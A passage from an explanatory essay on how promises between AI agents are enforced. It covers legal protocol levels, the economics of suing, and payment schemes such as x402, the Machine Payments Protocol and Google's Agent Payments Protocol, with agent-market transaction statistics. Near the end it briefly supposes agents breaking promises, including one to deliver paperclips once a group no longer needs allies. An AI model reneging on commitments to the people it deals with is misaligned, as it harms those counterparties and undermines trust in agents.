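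The American Arbitration Association says that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". Its podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol doesn't resolve model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority.

Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, a draft from before the launch, sets out four levels of protection. At the first, the seller only publishes its terms, and the buyer's agent accepts them by going ahead with the deal. According to the draft, there is no binding authority on whether this commits the agent's owner. The second level adds the checksum, and the third adds a digital signature from the buyer's side. The signature is better evidence of consent, but it doesn't settle whether the owner had authorised the agent to sign. The fourth specifies how and where the parties will resolve disputes.

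The protocol would only partly help in the processor deal. It could prove that the builder had promised a tenth of its profit, but not how much profit the builder had made. It also attaches the terms to a payment, and the builder pays nothing at the start, so the two agents might have to add a nominal payment to create the record.

Suing is also expensive. Suppose a claim costs $500 to pursue and has a 90% chance of success, and the loser has an 80% chance of being able to pay. The claim is worth pursuing only if the debt is more than $500/(0.9 × 0.8), or about $694. The average deal in Project Deal was worth $22. Legal backing could matter for a large promise such as the builder's, if the recipient's owner can find the builder's owner.

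### Shorter promises

Payment services for agents reduce the need for trust mainly by shortening the time a promise has to hold. With x402, a widely used method, an agent requests data, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached. The buyer has to trust the seller only briefly, and usually with a small sum.

The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo, can do something similar for services that take longer. The customer locks up a deposit and signs vouchers against it as the service continues. If each voucher pays for one cent's worth of service, neither side can lose much more than a cent when the other walks away.

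Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a person authorizes an agent by signing a mandate that either approves a particular purchase or sets limits within which the agent can buy alone. The mandate gives the seller evidence that the agent's owner stands behind the promise to pay, which Burgess's rule about promising on behalf of others would require. Hua and colleagues point out that this protocol has no rules for escrow, compensation or disputes, and that x402 doesn't provide escrow either.

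The sums are still small. ASPERN's running totals show 412,718 jobs between agents on Base and $1.0 million settled between agents. If the two figures cover the same jobs, the average job was worth about $2.40. ASPERN could match only 1,080 of 572,437 paying addresses to a named agent, so some of this business may involve people or simple scripts.

Most promises in these markets are therefore to pay a fixed sum or finish a small task soon. A promisee can easily work out what a payment in dollars is worth, and it can usually turn to a deposit, an employer or an owner if the agent breaks its promise. None of this is true of the builder's promise of a tenth of a year's profit, or of Reay's promise of paperclips after the group has outgrown its need for allies. The markets' designers have sensibly tried to avoid relying on an agent's word, so the markets provide little evidence of how much an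 agent's promise is worth on its own.
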